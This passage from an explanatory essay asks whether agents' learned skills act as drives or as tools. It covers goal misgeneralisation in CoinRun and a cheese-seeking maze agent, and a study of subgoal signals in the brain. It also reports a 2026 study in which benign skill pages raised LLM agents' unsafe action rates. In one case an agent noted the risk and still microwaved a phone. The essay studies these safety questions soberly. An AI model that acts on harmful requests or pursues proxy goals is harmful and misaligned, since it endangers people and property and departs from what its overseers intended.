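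A better test would leave blue out of the sequence, drop the rule that a wrong colour ends the attempt, and count the detours. Even a positive result would need careful interpretation, because the agents learned these skills by copying experts. In the grid, the experts followed shortest paths that the researchers had computed. The ant's experts had learned from a reward that included a bonus for moving in the right direction. Each code therefore reflects a goal someone set for an expert, and the training included nothing comparable to DIAYN's reward for being recognisable. No direct follow-up appears to have come out by October 2026.

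### Coins, cheese and the top right corner

Some older experiments separated an outcome from its reward, but in agents without distinct skills. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps from left to right through levels it hasn't seen before. In training, the rewarded coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents still jumped over the obstacles competently and ran to the end, often without collecting the coin. Agents missed the coin much less often when it had been placed at random in a few per cent of the training levels.

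The researchers called the result goal misgeneralisation. The end of the level had become a proxy goal, an outcome that an agent pursues because it occurred together with reward in training, and keeps pursuing when the two no longer occur together. The experiment resembles moving the warehouse shelf while leaving the window where it was. The agents coped with unfamiliar gaps and monsters, so they weren't replaying a fixed series of moves.

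It is harder to say exactly what they pursued. In a game where the whole level leads to the right, an agent that values reaching the end takes much the same path as one with a habit of moving right. The networks had also stopped learning by the time of the test, so they could not respond to the missing reward. It would have been more informative to test what the agents would give up to reach the end, or whether they would use a new way of getting there. And since a single policy learned everything from one task reward, reaching the end was never a separate skill that a controller could call or ignore.

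Work on a maze-running network from the same line of research went further by examining the network's internals. In training, the network's reward, a piece of cheese, had always been somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In 2023, Alex Turner, one of the two people who had proposed shard theory, and several colleagues studied what the network did when the cheese could be anywhere. Sometimes it went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner, depending on features of the layout such as how near the cheese was to its path. This fits shard theory's picture of influences that are active only in some situations, and Turner had predicted roughly this mixture.

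The researchers then ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, took the difference in its internal activity, and subtracted it while the agent was running. The agent behaved much as if there were no cheese. The researchers also found 11 channels (groups of units that respond to different places in the image) that tracked the cheese's position. By changing activity in these channels, they could partly steer the agent to squares they chose.

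These edits come closest to changing a value signal in an agent that learned its own goals, and they did change what the agent pursued. But an agent might ignore the cheese because it no longer values the cheese or because it no longer detects it. If an engineer blocked the warehouse robot's view of the window, the robot might stop going there even though v was still 5. The channels that tracked the cheese's position are as likely to be part of the network's perception as its evaluation, to the extent that this kind of network separates the two. An edit that lowered only the value would leave the agent able to use the cheese as a landmark, for example, or to avoid it if it brought a penalty.

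The training rewarded finding cheese, so an agent that keeps seeking cheese has kept its original goal. The corner is the interesting case for the drive reading, because it was only a place where cheese used to be. Brown and Young's 2026 free-choice experiments followed both studies more systematically, measuring consistent preferences over hundreds of pairs of objects. Their agents also learned one policy from one task reward.

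### A parcel on the way to a house

People have subgoals and skills they can use, and their brains may track progress towards each subgoal separately. Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues (2011), in *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, looked for evidence of this with a delivery game. Volunteers steered a truck to pick up a package, which was the subgoal, and then to a house, which was the goal. Sometimes the package jumped to a new location while the truck was on its way.

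The jump can separate progress toward the pickup from progress toward the delivery. Suppose the truck is 5 units from the package and the package is 5 units from the house. The package then jumps to a spot 3 units from the truck and 7 from the house. The total is still 10, so the volunteer is closer to the pickup but no closer to completing the delivery. All the spots that keep the total at 10 lie on an ellipse with the truck and the house at its foci.

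Reinforcement learning turns this into a prediction about error signals. When the situation changes unexpectedly, the error is the reward received plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the old one:

δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose each unit of distance travelled gives a reward of −1, with no discounting and no reward or movement at the instant of the jump. The value of the whole delivery is −10 both before and after the jump, so the error is 0. The value of the pickup alone rises from −5 to −3, an error of +2. An agent that learns each skill from its own reward would register this second error, but an agent that kept values only for the final goal would not.

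Brain measurements showed responses in the medial prefrontal cortex that fitted the error for the subgoal. Other studies had found errors for ordinary rewards in this area, which lies towards the front of the brain. Another study, by Carlos Diuk and colleagues in 2013, found signals for both goals and subgoals in the ventral striatum, which also responds to reward. The brain therefore seems to compute something like the progress reward that trains a skill, in regions that handle reward in general.

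Both readings predict this signal, so it does not favor the drive reading. Even on the affordance reading, a skill needs feedback on its own progress to improve, whatever the controller values. Andrew Barto, who worked on the playroom agent, was also an author of the 2011 study, and the term "pseudo-reward" suits its finding, since the signal could train the driving without affecting the choice of where to drive. The experiment measured a value signal but did not establish whether it influences that choice.

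Choices would be better evidence, but offering volunteers two packages with equal total trips, one with a nearer pickup, would give an ambiguous result whether or not they preferred the nearer one. Each trip includes one pickup, so a volunteer who valued pickups at v would add v to both and remain indifferent, unless earlier rewards counted for more. With γ at 0.9, v at 5 and one step per unit of distance, a pickup after 3 steps is worth 3.65 now and one after 7 steps is worth 2.39. Even then, volunteers might prefer the nearer package for another reason, such as wanting to get the fiddly part over with.

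Wiener and Mallot reported in 2003 that people finding their way prefer routes that cross into the next region sooner. They may value crossing the boundary for its own sake. It seems at least as likely that they plan the nearby part of a route in detail and the rest only roughly, which would lead them to cross early even if they didn't value crossing.

The warehouse test would also work with people. If volunteers accepted a longer trip to the house to make an extra pickup, and kept doing so after they understood that it earned nothing, the pickup would have a value beyond the delivery. The experimenter would still have to rule out politeness, since people in an experiment tend to do what they think it is about. No choice test can change the fact that the volunteers knew from the start that their job was to fetch and deliver packages, so they had not discovered the pickup for themselves before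 they had a task.

### Skills that are only text

In today's agents built on language models, a skill is often a page of written instructions, such as how to publish a post or recover from a failed file upload. The agent looks up the pages that seem relevant to a request and keeps them in its context while it works. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked whether such pages, when harmless, change what an agent does in response to a harmful request.

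They tested five fairly small language models on three benchmarks. The first has 150 pairs of harmless and harmful requests for household tasks by a simulated robot, the second has 101 pairs for tasks with online tools and services, and the third has 65 pairs for longer jobs on a computer. Each agent ran every request both without skills and with the three skill pages that best matched the request. Everything else stayed the same, including the safety instruction in the agent's prompt.

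Most of the skills came from the agents' own successful runs on harmless tasks. On average, they raised accuracy on harmless requests by 10.3 percentage points, but they also raised the unsafe action rate by 10.3 points. This rate is the share of harmful requests on which the agent took at least one action that broke the benchmark's safety rules. It rose in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.2 to 21 points. Skills that experts wrote from scratch had a similar effect, raising accuracy by 8.7 points and the unsafe action rate by 12.7.

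For example, in one pair of runs, the agent was asked to microwave a mobile phone. Without skills, it recognised the danger and refused. When given a general procedure for using household appliances, it noted the risk but still put the phone in the microwave and turned it on.

Besides the matched skills, the researchers then tried skills drawn at random from the same collection and neutral text of the same length that was unrelated to the task. The averages in the first row of this table are calculated from the published results for each model.

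| Text the agent received | Average unsafe action rate |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Neutral text | 39.1% |
| Random skills | 43.4% |
| Matched skills | 53.4% |

Random skills left the unsafe rate almost exactly the same as with no text. Apparently a procedure has to fit the request to affect the rate, which is evidence against a general tendency to do risky things whenever procedures are available. Neutral text lowered the rate by four points, which accounts for four of the 14 points between neutral text and matched skills.

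Improving the skills didn't make the agent safer. In another experiment, an editor model revised the skill pages over 100 rounds, keeping revisions that did better on harmless tasks. Accuracy rose by a further 9.6 points, the unsafe rate by 4.9 and the share of harmful requests that the agent completed by 5.4. The editor saw no harmful requests, so it wasn't selecting for or against pages that would help with them.

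This is roughly the opposite of what happened with the skills learned from crowd preferences, which made agents safer. In that case the controller could call only safe skills, whereas the language-model agents keep every action they had before, and the page only makes one course of action easier or more obvious.

### Capability or a pull towards the procedure

The simplest explanation is that the agent was already willing to act on a harmful request but did not know how, and the skill supplied the missing steps. Another possible explanation is that having a ready procedure leads the agent to act on requests it would otherwise have refused. Both can raise the unsafe rate by the same amount. Suppose that out of 100 harmful requests, an agent refuses 40, does something unsafe on 40, and tries to comply with the other 20 but gets stuck before doing any harm. Its unsafe rate is 40%. If skills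 help it get far enough to do harm in 10 of those 20 attempts, the rate rises to 50%. The rate also rises to 50% if skills instead lead it to act unsafely on 10 of the 40 requests it had refused and change nothing else.

Several results fit the capability explanation. The skills had to match the request, and better skills had a larger effect. In experiments with one of the models, Qwen3-30B, the steps in a skill also mattered more consistently than its description. The figures are unsafe action rates in per cent.

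| Text given to Qwen3-30B | Household | Online tools | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 22.8 | 53.8 |
| Skill without its steps | 67.3 | 16.8 | 58.5 |
| Record of the run behind the skill | 70.7 | 24.8 | 60.0 |
| Skill without its description | 78.7 | 35.6 | 64.6 |
| Full skill | 86.7 | 30.7 | 66.2 |

Without the steps, the unsafe rate fell back to somewhere near its level without skills, and below it on two of the three benchmarks.

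Some results in the same table don't fit this explanation well. A record of the original run shows the agent which actions worked, yet it hardly raised the unsafe rate on the first two benchmarks, and in every case it had less effect than the skill distilled from it. If missing knowledge were the whole problem, the record should have come closer to the skill's effect. The skill may work partly because it is phrased as instructions to carry out. But it is also shorter and clearer than the record, so it may just convey the same knowledge better. Zhang and colleagues point out that distilling a run changes its wording, structure and level of detail together, and that their comparison can't separate the effects of these changes.

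In the published figures, unsafe actions tended to rise least in the combinations where skills helped most with harmless tasks, with a correlation of about −0.6 across the 15 combinations. On the computer tasks, skills raised Nemotron-30B's accuracy by 23.7 points and its unsafe rate by only 1.2, while Mistral-24B's accuracy rose by 1.5 points and its unsafe rate by 16.4. If skills worked only by making agents more capable, the two increases should tend to go together, so this pattern makes it hard to treat both as one general gain in ability. This is a rough check with few data points. Nemotron's unsafe rate was already 65.5% and had less room to rise, and an agent may be stuck on different things in harmless and harmful requests.

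Without skills, Qwen3-30B handled 151 of 316 harmful requests without taking an unsafe action. With skills, it took an unsafe action on 50 of those 151 and avoided one on 11 of the other 165. In 24 of the 50 newly unsafe runs, the agent broke a safety rule but didn't finish what the user had asked for. This doesn't show that the agent was following the procedure for its own sake, because a partly capable agent that got further than before and then failed would produce the same result. It would help more to know how many of the 151 safe runs were refusals and how many were failed attempts. The microwave case shows that at least one was a refusal.

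Even a real pull towards the procedure would not amount to a drive. The models' weights never changed, so no preference can have formed through practising the skills. The pages can influence the agent only once it reads them, and that influence presumably ends when they are gone. The harmful outcome also came from the user, since no skill was about heating phones. If the agent had acquired an interest in running the microwave, it should sometimes start the procedure when asked to do something else in the same kitchen, and look for another way to heat things when the page was missing. The random-skill condition partly tests the first prediction, but its results cover only unsafe actions, so they would not show an agent running an irrelevant but harmless procedure.

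A checker that reviewed each action before it happened cut Qwen3-30B's unsafe rate with skills by 24 to 46 points. This result is useful in practice but doesn't favor either reading, because the checker stops an action regardless of what led the agent to attempt it.

### Skills from exercises the agent sets itself

An agent can also acquire written skills by exploring without a task, which is closer to how DIAYN discovers skills. In *SKILLHARNESS*, Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that learns to use a computer by setting itself exercises. It divides what can be done on a computer into nine groups, such as creating, searching, sorting and deleting, and checks which groups its skills already cover. A language model then proposes exercises, each with a score that favours neglected groups. After each attempt, the system stores useful steps as a skill, along with lessons from failures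 and conditions for using the skill again, such as a requirement that the user agree before the agent submits any data.

The score works rather like an intrinsic objective. It rewards coverage, and it fades for a group once the agent has learned skills there, as the playroom agent's interest in the light did. After exploration, at the task stage, the planner receives the current screen, the skills that seem relevant, the safety policy and the history so far, but no coverage scores. The skills are affordances by design, because the planner can ignore all of them and let the language model work out the next step, and it must do so when a skill's conditions don't hold.

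In experiments on this system, the share of learned skills that were unsafe fell by 57.1% compared with earlier ways of learning skills, and the success rate on tasks rose by 19% on average. The difference in safety arises because methods that learn from every successful run also store any risky or accidental steps in that run, and the agent then repeats them each time it calls the skill. As with the cheetah that rolled, the objective leaves unwanted behavior in the skill itself.

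Chen and colleagues' system would be convenient for testing a separate question, whether the planner favours any skill for reasons other than the task, because it keeps the proposer, the skills and the planner apart and the skills are readable. An experimenter could give the planner two skills that complete the same job equally fast, one from a group that the exploration score had favoured heavily and one from a group it had favoured little. The experimenter would describe both in equally plain words and count how often the planner calls each. If the planner and the proposer ran on the same language model, the experimenter should also repeat the count with a different model as the planner, since a shared model might favour the same skills in both roles.
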